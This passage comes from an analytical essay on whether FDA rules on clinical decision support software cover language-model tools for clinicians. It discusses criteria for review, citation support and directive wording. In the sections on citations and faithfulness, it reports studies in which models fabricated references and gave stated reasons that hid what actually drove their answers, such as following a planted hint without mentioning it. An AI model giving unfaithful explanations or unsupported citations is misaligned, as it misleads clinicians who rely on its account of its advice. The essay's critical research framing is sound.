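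Cassidy, a leading critic of the FDA's guidance, draws the same basic line as the agency between supporting clinicians and directing them. His letter describes the exemption as covering software that "supplements and does not direct a provider's delivery of care", although the word "direct" is not in Criterion 3. He does not accept, however, that software directs a clinician by giving a single recommendation.

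Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, objected on practical grounds. Healthcare Dive reported that in early 2025 he urged the agency to return to an older interpretation that would exempt more software. It also noted that he was a partner in a venture capital firm and sat on the board of Tempus AI. He warned that the FDA's position could "impede or even block" the use of advanced analytical tools within electronic medical records, according to RAPS. He was concerned that developers would deliberately make their software less capable to avoid regulation.

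### How strong is the FDA's case?

Other parts of the statute also support leaving the clinician in charge. Criterion 4 and the factors the Secretary must weigh before regulating an excluded function both rest on the assumption that the clinician's own judgment comes first. It would be strange for Congress to care about that judgment and also exempt software designed to replace it. A program should therefore not qualify for the exemption merely by labeling its orders "recommendations".

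The FDA has a weaker case for treating a single answer as a directive. A specialist who suggests one drug to a colleague has made a recommendation in the ordinary sense. Covington thought the FDA placed significant weight on the plural "recommendations" in its 2022 guidance, but Criterion 4 refers to reliance on "any of such recommendations", which suggests that Congress also had individual recommendations in mind.

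In 2022 the FDA's main reason for its rule against specific outputs was that people may be more likely to accept a suggestion without looking further when it is the only one than when it is part of a list. The agency treated this tendency as part of automation bias and supported its account of that bias with one 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. The 2026 guidance discusses automation bias under Criterion 4 and no longer compares single answers with lists. The rule remains under Criterion 3, but the FDA has removed much of its explanation.

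In its 2026 policy, the FDA gives the critics much of what they wanted for single recommendations without conceding anything about the law. This probably makes a court ruling less likely, since a company that the FDA leaves alone has little reason to sue. The FDA would still regulate software that picks one of several appropriate options, while the coalition would leave it unregulated if the clinician can see the reasoning.

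Some developers found the clarity of the stricter 2022 guidance helpful, according to MedTech Dive. They include Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing heart algorithms. A rule that counts every risk score as a device is at least easy to apply, and it lets the FDA ask for evidence that a score is accurate before doctors use it.

Gonzalez and Newberger, who generally think the FDA has been too cautious about low-risk software, question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They are concerned about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. A doctor who sees that a patient has a 12 percent risk of a cardiovascular event can check the patient's weight, smoking history and blood pressure. But to tell whether 12 percent is right, the doctor would need records of many similar patients, showing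 whether about 12 in every 100 had an event.

The FDA recommends that makers describe their validation studies to clinicians as part of meeting Criterion 4, but under enforcement discretion it does not examine those studies before sale. Language models widen this gap between what the FDA recommends and what it checks, because they can produce a percentage on request without using a validated formula. A function that did this would probably not meet Criterion 4, so the FDA could regulate it, but only after learning that it existed.

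## When can a clinician review the basis of a language model's answer?

Software that meets the first three criteria can still be a device if it fails Criterion 4, which requires that its maker intend clinicians to be able to check the basis of its advice. A language model can give reasons and references for almost any answer, but the references may not support the answer, and the reasons may have little to do with how the model produced it.

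### What the FDA recommends disclosing

The FDA recommends that the maker tell clinicians:

- what the product is for, which clinicians should use it and for which patients;
- what medical information it needs, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and how good the data must be;
- how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, in plain language; and
- which relevant facts about the patient the software used, and which were missing, corrupted or unexpected.

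Most of this information can go in the labeling, but the facts about the patient have to appear with the output. The description of the algorithm should cover the general method, the data it relies on and the results of clinical studies. A clinician could then judge whether the data came from similar patients and identify groups for which the software is untested or unreliable.

The FDA wants this information no matter how complex the software is, even if the method is proprietary. Some makers may need to run usability tests to find out whether clinicians can review the basis of the advice.

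The 2022 guidance had a similar list, which Gonzalez and Newberger say seemed "virtually impossible to meet", partly because developers did not want to reveal proprietary information. The 2026 version keeps most of the list but seems to call for less detail. It recommends that makers tailor their summary of the method to the user and the setting, and avoid information overload by putting what matters most to the decision first and making further detail available. This is sensible, since a doctor between appointments will not read a long validation report. But the maker then chooses what the doctor sees first, and the doctor can easily miss a limitation that takes several clicks to find.

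### Lists of options that pass and fail

Software can fail Criterion 4 even if it only lists options and the decision is not urgent. The FDA's guidance gives two examples, along with similar software that passes.

In one of the passing examples, software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It takes the patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics from the medical record and names the practice guidelines it applies to them. It shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria for each treatment, and whether any expected information was missing from the record. A doctor with enough time could open the guidelines and work out the list without the software.

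One of the failing examples is software that lists follow-up options after a routine mammogram. Its maker trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and summarizes its performance. The labeling gives the software's purpose, users and patients. But the doctor cannot tell which information the software used from the record or the radiologist's report, or which variables most influenced its recommendations. The maker also does not say whether it kept the development and validation data separate, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity. Without those details, the doctor cannot judge whether the results apply to other patients.

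The other two examples are almost the same product. Each searches a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, then ranks treatments by their reported outcomes.

| What the clinician receives | Cancer drugs (not a device) | Depression treatments (a device) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient information used | Identified | Identified |
| Studies relied on | Full reports identified, with a summary of each study's strength | Full reports not available |
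| Studies that best match the patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Drug warnings and contraindications | Provided | Not provided |

The maker of the depression software could probably fix these problems without changing the algorithm by supplying the study reports, pointing out the closest matches and adding the warnings. It is less clear whether a link to a paywalled article would be enough. The cancer software "clearly identified" its study reports, while the FDA faults the depression software because the full report "is not made available to the user".

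### Why urgent decisions fail

The FDA says software that its maker intends for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet Criterion 4 because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice, so better disclosure cannot make it qualify. One example is software that uses a patient's symptoms, earlier diagnosis and blood level of digoxin, a heart drug, to assess the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicate an antidote for patients at high risk. A doctor could type all of this information into a chatbot.

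The FDA's reasoning is based on concern about automation bias, which it defines as people's tendency "to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". This bias can lead a clinician to follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the software gave no prompt (an error of omission). The FDA says the bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. The agency also considers the software's level of automation but does not explain how to assess it.

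Cooley calls this reasoning controversial because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and because the 2004 paper behind the FDA's account of automation bias predates the widespread use of smartphones. The paper's age matters less than whether later experiments on clinicians' reliance support it. The point about everyday practice is stronger, because in an emergency the alternative to software may be a tired doctor's memory. This suggests the software could be useful, but not that the doctor can check it. If the software is good enough to follow unchecked, its maker can present the evidence to the FDA in an application.

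The wording of Criterion 4 does not mention urgency. However, the factors the Secretary must weigh before regulating an excluded function include whether there is a reasonable opportunity for review. This suggests that Congress cared about time for review but may have expected the Secretary to address a lack of it through that formal procedure.

The rule is difficult to apply to a chatbot for doctors, because they can ask it about next month's cholesterol check or about a patient who is collapsing. The maker can state that the product is not for emergencies, but that would not settle its intended use. Each of the FDA's examples has a single purpose, so they do not show how much emergency use it would take to change the status of a more general tool.

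### What a language model's answer is based on

A language model can answer a medical question from its weights, the numerical values that training adjusts. The doctor then has no particular source document to check. If the doctor asks for references, the model can generate them in the same way as the rest of the text, so some may not exist. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 did at least as well as senior orthopedic trainees on a 2024 training exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. This happened even when the answer was correct and the reasoning otherwise sound.

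Many medical tools use retrieval-augmented generation instead. The software searches for relevant documents and adds their text to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer with citations the doctor can check. Retrieval also makes it easier to use current guidelines, whereas a model's weights may reflect older ones. The FDA recommends keeping sources up to date and suggests identifying guidelines by date or version.

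A model that retrieves documents can still use what it learned in training. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a supporting document. The citation is correct, but the model might have given the same answer without the document. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources, so their citations cannot be faithful in this sense. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in a non-medical experiment.

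A language model can meet some of the FDA's recommendations more easily than others. The company behind a tool for cancer specialists can state the tool's purpose, users and patients in a paragraph. A general-purpose chatbot has no defined patient population. Its text box has no required fields, so a doctor who asks for an antibiotic dose may leave out the patient's kidney function and get an answer anyway. A developer can instruct the model to ask for missing facts, but would need to test how reliably it does so.

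Describing how the tool was developed and validated is probably the hardest part of meeting Criterion 4. The FDA accepts machine learning as a general approach, so a tool does not fail just because it uses a language model. However, the mammography software failed partly because its maker did not describe 100,000 cases in enough detail, and the text used to train a language model is far larger and more varied. Exam results do not make up for a poor description, because a doctor needs to know how well the tool performs on questions like the one at hand.

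### Do citations support the sentences they follow?

A source list can look more useful than it is. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the specific claim and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. Clinical search tools now generally cite sources that exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a retrieval-based tool for clinicians, gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, also found that the tool avoided fabricated citations, although its accuracy varied in complex cases.

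Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford tested how well sources support the answers of five models to 1,200 medical questions. Their method, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and uses GPT-4 to compare each statement with the sources provided. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reports that about 30% of the statements from the best system, GPT-4 with web search, were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers had at least one unsupported statement. One answer recommended a starting dose for an older type of defibrillator but cited a real page that discussed only the newer type, so a doctor who only glanced at the page might not have noticed the mismatch.

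Those models are now very old, but the problem persists. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). The summaries contained 24,060 statements, about half of which the researchers could check against cited pages. After correcting for errors by their automated checker, they estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements they could check (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Of all the statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the summary included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

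Agnoli and colleagues also graded the summaries against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between those grades and how well the citations supported the text. Summaries without citations scored about as well as those with them. The study could not determine why. The model may have relied mostly on its weights, or the system may have found the citations after the summary was written.

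AI Overviews are a consumer product. A clinical tool that searches only guidelines and journals may do much better, but there is less evidence about such tools. Paije Wilson and four colleagues found inaccuracies in how OpenEvidence summarizes its sources, according to *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from WHSLA, a group of health librarians. The notice gives no indication of how common the inaccuracies were.

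In a larger study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which system wrote each answer. The 620 main questions came from real users of OpenEvidence. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures, including source quality and verifiability, by margins of 25 to 39 percentage points.

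This is good evidence that physicians liked the answers, but not that they could check them. In the main analysis, the physicians saw only the text, without citations. Agreement between raters about verifiability was only 9% on a scale where zero means no better than chance. Results were similar for physicians who did see citations, but the study still measured preference, not whether each source supported the claim. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys.

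Checking a citation properly takes some effort. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* advises readers to read the original passage instead of the model's paraphrase, and to check a guideline recommendation against the issuing organization's current publication. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands described quicker methods, such as relying on gut feeling or looking at which sources a tool had used. Checking the references gave them a sense of security. But recognizing a reputable source is only a partial check, because the source may not support the sentence that cites it.

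Developers can make the basis of an answer easier to review. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that breaks an answer into single claims and links each one to its source documents. It cites a randomized study in which clinicians trusted recommendations much more when they were presented this way, with links to guidelines. Higher trust does not show that the clinicians used the links, though the result is encouraging if they did.

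### Do stated reasons reflect how the model reached its answer?

A model can also generate an explanation of its advice, for example by naming the symptoms that point to a diagnosis. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. The text alone doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers change the question and see whether the answer changes.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. For each step of its reasoning, each model had to quote the words in the question it had used. The researchers then blacked out the quoted words one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

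*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 150 exam questions and six mostly smaller models. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23% of the time (21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones). Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average only about 9% of the concepts they cited overlapped.

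Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models often take a shortcut to the right answer and justify it afterwards. But some of these results could occur even if the models did use the reasons they gave, because several clues can support the same answer. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough, crackling lungs and an X-ray report would probably make the same diagnosis without knowing about the fever, even though the fever was one of the reasons. Easy cases tend to have more overlapping clues, which might explain why correct answers changed less often. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time cannot capture such combinations.

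In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues used another language model to write realistic variations of the questions instead of just deleting words. They found that information about clinical tests tended to have a relatively large effect on the answers, but the models' explanations did not consistently reflect this. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

The clearest evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question, such as a statement that option B was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the suggested answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Overlapping clues cannot explain these omissions, because the hint clearly changed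 many of the answers.

Similarly, a doctor who adds "probably just reflux" to a question about chest pain might get reflux back as the diagnosis, along with medical reasons that look independent of the doctor's guess. The experiment tested only explicit hints in multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how much such a casual remark would affect the answer.

### Does the doctor need to know how the model works?

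On one reading of Criterion 4, these problems matter less than they seem to. The statute refers to the basis for the recommendation, and in the kidney disease example that basis is a set of practice guidelines. If a model recommends a drug dose and links to the current drug label, the doctor can open the label and confirm the dose. The label justifies the dose whether the model used the label or relied on its weights. Doctors similarly take advice from colleagues without knowing exactly how they arrived at it. On this reading, the citation must be correct, but it need not be faithful to how the model produced its answer.

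However, the FDA's examples support a stricter reading. The mammography software failed partly because the doctor could not see which variables had influenced its recommendations. The agency also says that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient. Both points concern how the software reached its result, and the experiments suggest that a language model's own account of this is unreliable. A fluent explanation may also persuade a busy doctor that opening the source is unnecessary.

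The first reading works well when a source answers the question directly, as a drug label usually does for a standard dose. It works less well when the answer depends on several considerations. For example, a model might rank three blood pressure drugs for a patient who has kidney disease and a history of falls. Each citation might correctly show that one of the drugs lowers blood pressure, while none supports the ranking. For the cancer software, the FDA expects the clinician to see the basis of the software's ranking as well as the studies.

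Citations also cannot show a doctor what an answer left out. Agnoli and colleagues found that missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that Google's summaries lost. If an answer omits a drug's danger in pregnancy, every sentence in it may still be correctly cited. To notice the omission, the doctor would have to know about the danger already or read beyond the cited passage.

A doctor may therefore be able to review some of a chatbot's answers but not others. A developer could make more of them reviewable by having the model answer only from retrieved guidelines, quote the relevant passages and show how the patient's details match them. The model could also decline to rank treatments when no source supports a ranking. This tool would be much closer to the FDA's kidney disease example, but less useful for the difficult cases in which doctors most want advice.

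### What the maker intends and what clinicians do

Criterion 4 depends on what the maker intends, not directly on whether clinicians check the advice. A tool could meet it even if most doctors never opened a source. If a tool gives no sources, it could fail even if every doctor looked up the answer elsewhere.

A maker cannot satisfy the criterion just by telling doctors to verify everything, because design and marketing count too. Links to the exact passages that support an answer suggest that the maker wants doctors to check it, while an advertisement promising that they will never have to read another guideline suggests the opposite. Usability testing can show whether doctors are able to review the basis of an answer, but not whether they will do so after a long shift.

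A maker that records clicks may learn that doctors open the sources for only one answer in a hundred. Such knowledge can be evidence of intent, but the FDA has not said whether it would use click data to argue that a maker intends doctors to rely primarily on its software. The argument would be stronger if the maker knew that doctors were acting on unchecked answers and then made the sources harder to find.

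## Does confident or hedged wording change an answer's legal status?

A company can change how a language model phrases its advice far more easily than it can change what the advice is based on. One line in the model's instructions may be enough to turn "start" into "consider" in nearly every answer. If this rewording also changed the product's legal status, the company could escape device regulation by editing a sentence, even though doctors would still get the same advice.

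Answers can differ in grammatical force ("consider this drug" or "start this drug"), specificity (naming one drug or several), and stated certainty ("this could be pneumonia" or "this is pneumonia"). These features can vary independently. For example, "It might be worth thinking about drug X" is gentle and unsure, but it still names only one drug.

### Which of these does the law mention?

Criterion 3 of the statute refers only to "supporting or providing recommendations". The finer distinctions come from the FDA's interpretation of that phrase.

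Specificity is the most firmly established factor in that interpretation. The FDA accepts lists of options but rejects a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive".

The FDA does not use the word "directive" in a grammatical sense. One of its examples of a specific treatment directive is software that turns scans into 3D models for planning orthopedic or dental surgery, even though a 3D model contains no written commands. The FDA also accepts some forceful messages, such as advice to discontinue a redundant test order. Three of its seven examples of single-answer software under enforcement discretion describe the output as something "for an HCP to consider", but that phrase seems to describe the clinician's role, and the FDA doesn't ask makers to display it.

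How certain an answer sounds matters least to its legal status. In two of the FDA's examples, software analyzes the same five gaps between heartbeats. One version diagnoses atrial fibrillation, while the other identifies only a "possible heart rhythm irregularity" and recommends follow-up testing. The FDA says both fail Criterion 3, so the word "possible" evidently did not help the second version meet it. Both versions also fail Criteria 1 and 2, so meeting Criterion 3 would not have changed their status.

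Hedging can even weaken a maker's position. The FDA's enforcement discretion covers software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. A tool that says only "possibly pneumonia" while heart failure remains plausible has a poor claim to that discretion, while one that correctly says "almost certainly pneumonia" has a better claim. The discretion depends on how improbable the alternatives are, regardless of how sure the model sounds. A hedge would help if it added an option, as in "pneumonia or heart failure", because the answer would then be a list.

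### One patient, eight answers

Suppose a doctor asks a language model about an adult with a fever, a cough and shortness of breath. The patient was in the hospital last month and took antibiotics there. Both facts make it more likely that the bacteria will resist the usual drugs.

Two examples in the FDA's guidance are close to this case. One is software that lists guideline-based diagnostic and treatment orders for adults with pneumonia symptoms. The FDA does not consider it a device if it also meets Criterion 4. The other is the software under enforcement discretion that recommends one antibiotic. It uses the same kinds of facts this doctor supplies, although the FDA does not name the illness.

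The table below classifies eight versions of the answer. The FDA classifies functions, not individual replies, so each row covers software that its maker intends to give answers of that type. The classifications are for cases where the doctor types in all the facts and, except in the last two rows, the software meets Criterion 4.

| Answer | Likely status | Stated in the guidance | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
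| A summary of the treatment guideline | Not a device | The FDA accepts software that matches a patient's details to treatment guidelines | That pneumonia is like the illnesses the FDA names, such as influenza |
| An unranked list of antibiotics | Not a device | The FDA accepts a list of order options for this kind of patient | Very little |
| A ranked list with reasons | Not a device | The FDA accepts prioritized lists of treatments | That the same holds for pneumonia |
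| "Consider drug X" | A device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules if X is the only appropriate option | The antibiotic example is nearly identical | That the FDA could enforce the rules if other drugs would do as well |
| "Start drug X now" | A device; enforcement is uncertain | Nothing about commands as such | That the change of verb leaves device status as it was |
| "Start drug X now. This is not medical advice." | The same as without the disclaimer | Nothing about disclaimers in an answer | The whole classification |
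| "Suspected sepsis: start drug X now" | A device that the FDA regulates | Sepsis alerts are devices, and software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4 | That the FDA would treat advice on a drug like an alert |
| "Start drug X now", addressed to the patient | A device | Software that gives patients recommendations is a device | Whether the FDA would enforce the rules, which depends on its other policies |

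The exclusion stops applying at the fourth row, where the software names one drug instead of several. Under the FDA's interpretation, the software is a device whether it says "consider drug X" or "start drug X now," so the choice of verb can affect only whether the agency enforces the rules.

It's hard to say whether phrasing an answer as a command, rather than as "consider drug X", would change its legal status. The FDA extends its enforcement discretion to functions that fail only Criterion 3, when only one option is clinically appropriate, and a command does not obviously violate either condition. But the antibiotic in the FDA's example is for the clinician "to consider", and at the March 2026 town hall Deoras gave directing the clinician's judgment as one reason for regulating software that makes definitive diagnoses. A cautious company would avoid the command, though that may not solve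 much, since "consider drug X" also depends on the FDA's discretion.

The word "now" probably matters less than the urgency of the decision. In the sepsis row, the doctor may have too little time to check the advice, so the function would fail Criterion 4 even if it listed four antibiotics. Serious illness alone does not make a function fail, since the FDA's examples of software that can fall outside regulation include standard order sets for admission to critical care.

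The same wording can have a different legal status depending on who receives it. If the software sent the ranked list to the patient instead of the doctor, the exclusion for clinicians' decision support would no longer apply.

### How the FDA's discussion paper ranks outputs

The FDA considered wording more directly in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the discussion paper sets no policy and is relevant only to functions that are already devices. The FDA's remarks about wording therefore concern how risky a device is, not how to interpret Criterion 3, though they may indicate how the agency thinks about directives.

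The paper's first scale describes the software's activity. Crowell lists four positions:

- **Informational, non-directive:** for example, a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
- **Informational, action-directing:** for example, a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- **Action-taking, supervised by a clinician.**
- **Action-taking, fully autonomous.**

Taking action includes assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders. For the patient with pneumonia symptoms, an estimate of the risk of dying within a month would presumably be non-directive, and "start drug X now" would be action-directing. Software that prepared the prescription for a doctor to approve would be taking action under supervision, while software that sent it to the pharmacy by itself would be autonomous. The text on the screen could be identical in both cases.

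The second scale runs from limited to severe consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA paper's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain, or how to adjust a dose of basal (long-acting) insulin, ranks high even though the software only provides information. Among functions that act autonomously, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than initiating orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke.

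*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the framework to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. As software becomes more autonomous, human oversight decreases and a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. The activity scale does not assess tone separately, though by the same logic a confident tone could matter because it might discourage a doctor from checking the output. According to Innolitics, the paper's testing proposals would count false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure.

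The paper treats the difference between non-directive and action-directing outputs as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render, a reply may count as more directive if it is more specific, is tailored to one patient or points toward a particular action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" or "should". For example, a model might write, "Patients with this history usually receive drug X." This describes other patients, but a doctor who has just described a patient with that history will understand it as advice. Gentle wording therefore does not necessarily make an output less directive, although forceful wording may make it more so, as in the example about emergency care.

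The paper and the guidance also use similar words for different things. In the paper, a cardiovascular risk score is a standard example of non-directive information. Under the guidance, software that gives a clinician a single cardiovascular risk prediction fails Criterion 3 and so needs enforcement discretion. Arnold & Porter notes that the two frameworks overlap but do not match exactly. A function the paper would call non-directive may therefore fail Criterion 3. Covington also finds it unclear how the paper's scales relate to the existing device Classes I, II and III.

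The paper includes 26 questions and, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, has received more than 500 comments, so the framework may be quite different if it ever becomes guidance.

### Do caveats make an answer less directive?

Law firms and consultants differ in how confidently they describe the paper's position on caveats. Hall Render reports that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive if it otherwise directs action. Crowell says the FDA is considering whether it does. Innolitics says flatly that it does not. The first two descriptions fit the paper better, because it only invites comments.

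The FDA's doubt is reasonable. Suppose a chatbot tells the patient with pneumonia symptoms, "Take the antibiotics left over from your hospital stay tonight, and talk to your doctor." The patient can take the antibiotics immediately but may have to wait days for an appointment. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not withdraw the instruction or explain what is wrong with it.

For a doctor, the equivalent caveat might be "The final decision rests with the treating physician." This is true whether or not the software displays it, and it gives the doctor nothing to check. "This is not medical advice" is even weaker when it follows the name of a drug chosen for a particular patient. Under device law, a label already carries less weight when it contradicts what the seller is doing, as happened with synthetic marijuana labeled "not for human consumption."

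Other caveats change the advice itself. "This assumes no penicillin allergy, because the question did not mention one" identifies a missing fact, information of the kind the FDA recommends giving clinicians under Criterion 4. "If the patient took drug X last month, drug Y is a better choice" adds an option and a reason for choosing it. Caveats like these could strengthen a maker's legal position because they give the doctor more information for judging the advice.

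Some of the FDA's examples include what looks like a caveat. A clinician should review, revise and finalize the treatment plan for cognitive impairment and the summary of a radiologist's findings. This wording describes how the maker intends clinicians to use the product. An order that stays in draft until the doctor has edited and signed it would be good evidence of that intention, and much stronger evidence than a line of small print beneath a finished order.

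Software can be a medical device even if a health care professional (HCP) genuinely reviews its output. The first device on the FDA's list is software that creates a radiation therapy plan from a patient's scans "for review by an HCP", but the FDA still says it provides a specific treatment directive.

### Conversations that become more directive

Doctors usually ask a chatbot more than one question. The doctor treating the patient with pneumonia symptoms might first ask what the current guideline recommends and get a summary. The doctor then mentions the recent hospital stay and the earlier antibiotics, and the chatbot narrows the options to three. The doctor asks which one it would choose, and it names drug X. When the doctor adds that the patient's blood pressure is falling, the chatbot replies that this may be sepsis and that treatment should start immediately.

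Within a few minutes, the conversation has moved from the first row of the table to the seventh. The doctor prompted each step, no single step was strange, and nobody changed the software's label or design.

The discussion paper raises this problem. According to Crowell, the FDA is assessing the risk of conversational devices "across realistic conversational trajectories". A company that tested only first replies would miss most of what happened in this example. But the paper is about device risk and does not explain how to apply the four criteria to a conversation that begins outside device law and ends inside it.

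One approach is to treat the guideline summary, the list and the choice of drug as separate functions, as the FDA would if a product had a separate button for each. The summary would then stay unregulated whatever came after it. This follows the FDA's usual method, but the later answers depend on the earlier ones, and the doctor sees no boundary between them.

The alternative is to treat the whole conversation as one function and ask how far the chatbot's maker intends it to go. If the maker designed the chatbot to keep answering until the doctor has a decision, the final recommendation is part of its purpose, even if most doctors stop at the summary. This approach seems closer to how people use chatbots, but it would also classify many tools as medical devices because of conversations that few users ever have.

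A conversation can also make the basis of the advice harder to review. The first answer may link to a guideline that fully supports it. By the fourth, the answer depends on the patient's history, the model's own ranking of the drugs and a new fact about blood pressure, but the guideline may still be the only source on the screen. A doctor who checked the guideline at the start could easily believe they had checked the final recommendation too.

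Developers could limit this by having the tool return to the list whenever a doctor asks it to choose, or by having it stop giving treatment advice when the doctor describes an emergency and refer the doctor to the hospital's protocol. They could also take the medical decision away from the language model. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. In a product like that, fixed rules determine the medical content even if the wording varies from one patient to the next.

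### Is wording only cosmetic?

A maker could argue with good reason that wording is irrelevant because device status depends on intended use. All four criteria concern what the maker intends, and products with different purposes can produce the same sentence. A digital textbook might include an instruction to start drug X for a certain type of pneumonia as reference information for every reader. A clinical tool might use the same words to present a choice it made for one patient after analyzing that patient's history and rejecting the alternatives.

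The objection is also a reason not to let a maker escape regulation by softening a verb. Replacing "start" with "consider" does not make the software more accurate, give the doctor another option or reveal the reasons for the choice. If the doctor was going to rely on the software too much, the main protection would be a small change in wording.

But the objection goes too far if it covers how specific an answer is. Criterion 3 concerns the kind of help the maker intends to provide, and at least on the FDA's reading, that includes the number of options the tool gives. A company that builds a tool to list suitable antibiotics intends a different use from a company that builds one to pick the antibiotic, and the tools' outputs differ accordingly.

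Phrasing an answer as a command or a suggestion has little effect in itself on the answer's legal status, but it can be evidence of what the company intends. If a company deliberately words its tool's answers as commands, that suggests it wants doctors to obey them. Gentle wording is weaker evidence of intent, because a company that wants obedience can easily add "consider." Courts and regulators have good reason to give less weight to evidence that a company can so easily produce in its own favor.

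### Can a model's usual answers show its intended use?

If legal status depends on intended use, a critic of the company could argue that when a model regularly tells doctors which drug to start, those answers may be evidence of what the company intends. The regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, does not mention the output of AI models, but it allows the FDA to consider a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how people use it. A model's usual answers could be relevant to both.

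The law firm Hall Render recommends that companies look at realistic outputs and user interactions, as well as product claims, when deciding whether a function is a medical device. Crowell, another law firm, suggests that companies reconsider earlier decisions that their tools were outside the FDA's jurisdiction, particularly if the output could foreseeably direct a patient or clinician toward a specific action. But the FDA has not said that a tool's usual output is enough to establish its intended use.

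The argument is strongest when the company controls how the model usually answers. The company chooses how to train or instruct the model, tests it before release and can often examine its answers afterwards. Suppose a company sells a tool "for looking up guidelines", but the tool usually answers pneumonia questions by naming one drug. If the company knows this and doesn't change the tool, the label describes only part of what it is selling. This resembles the case of the stent maker whose label named one part of the body while the stent's size suited another.

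The comparison with a stent is imperfect, though. A stent has the size its maker gave it, whereas a model's answer also depends on the question and partly on chance. A doctor who insists on a single name will probably get one, even from a tool designed to give lists. Some outputs are plainly mistakes. When a tool for summarizing medical visits hallucinates a diagnosis, nobody would conclude that its maker intended it to. If every unwanted answer counted as proof of intent, a product's intended purpose would mean little.

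Frequency should therefore matter, along with how hard the user had to push and what the company did when it found out. Suppose a tester sends the guideline tool 1,000 ordinary questions that ask only for the treatment options. If it names a single drug 5 times, those answers look like lapses, but if it does so 600 times, and the next version does the same, naming a drug is how the product works. An advertisement praising its "one clear answer" would strengthen the case. If the company instead corrected the model and the number fell sharply, the tests would support its claim that it sells a guideline tool. No regulation or guidance sets a threshold between these cases.

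The argument is also easier to make against a clinical tool than against a general-purpose chatbot. The maker of a clinical tool already admits a medical purpose, so the outputs are needed only as evidence of whether the tool supports clinicians' judgment or directs it. With a general-purpose chatbot, the outputs would have to help establish that it has a medical purpose at all. Its maker could answer that the chatbot's responses about car repairs and recipes are just as decisive, so its directness reflects a general style. The FDA could reply that a company may intend its product for many purposes, including medical ones.

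If outputs count as evidence, companies may have a reason to avoid examining them closely. Measuring how often a model gives directives creates a record of what the company knew, and without that record the company can more easily claim that each directive was unexpected. The objective test in 801.4 limits this advantage, because a product's design and marketing still count as evidence even if the company never checked its outputs. But the case is easier to prove when the company knew, so the FDA should make clear that it will treat testing followed by correction as evidence in a company's favor.

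## What do experiments show about wording and reliance?

The FDA's distinction between recommendations and directives is useful only if developers can control which of the two a model gives, and if clinicians rely less on recommendations than on directives. Several experiments bear on these conditions, although few of the researchers designed them with the FDA's distinction in mind.

### Do models follow an instruction to avoid directives?

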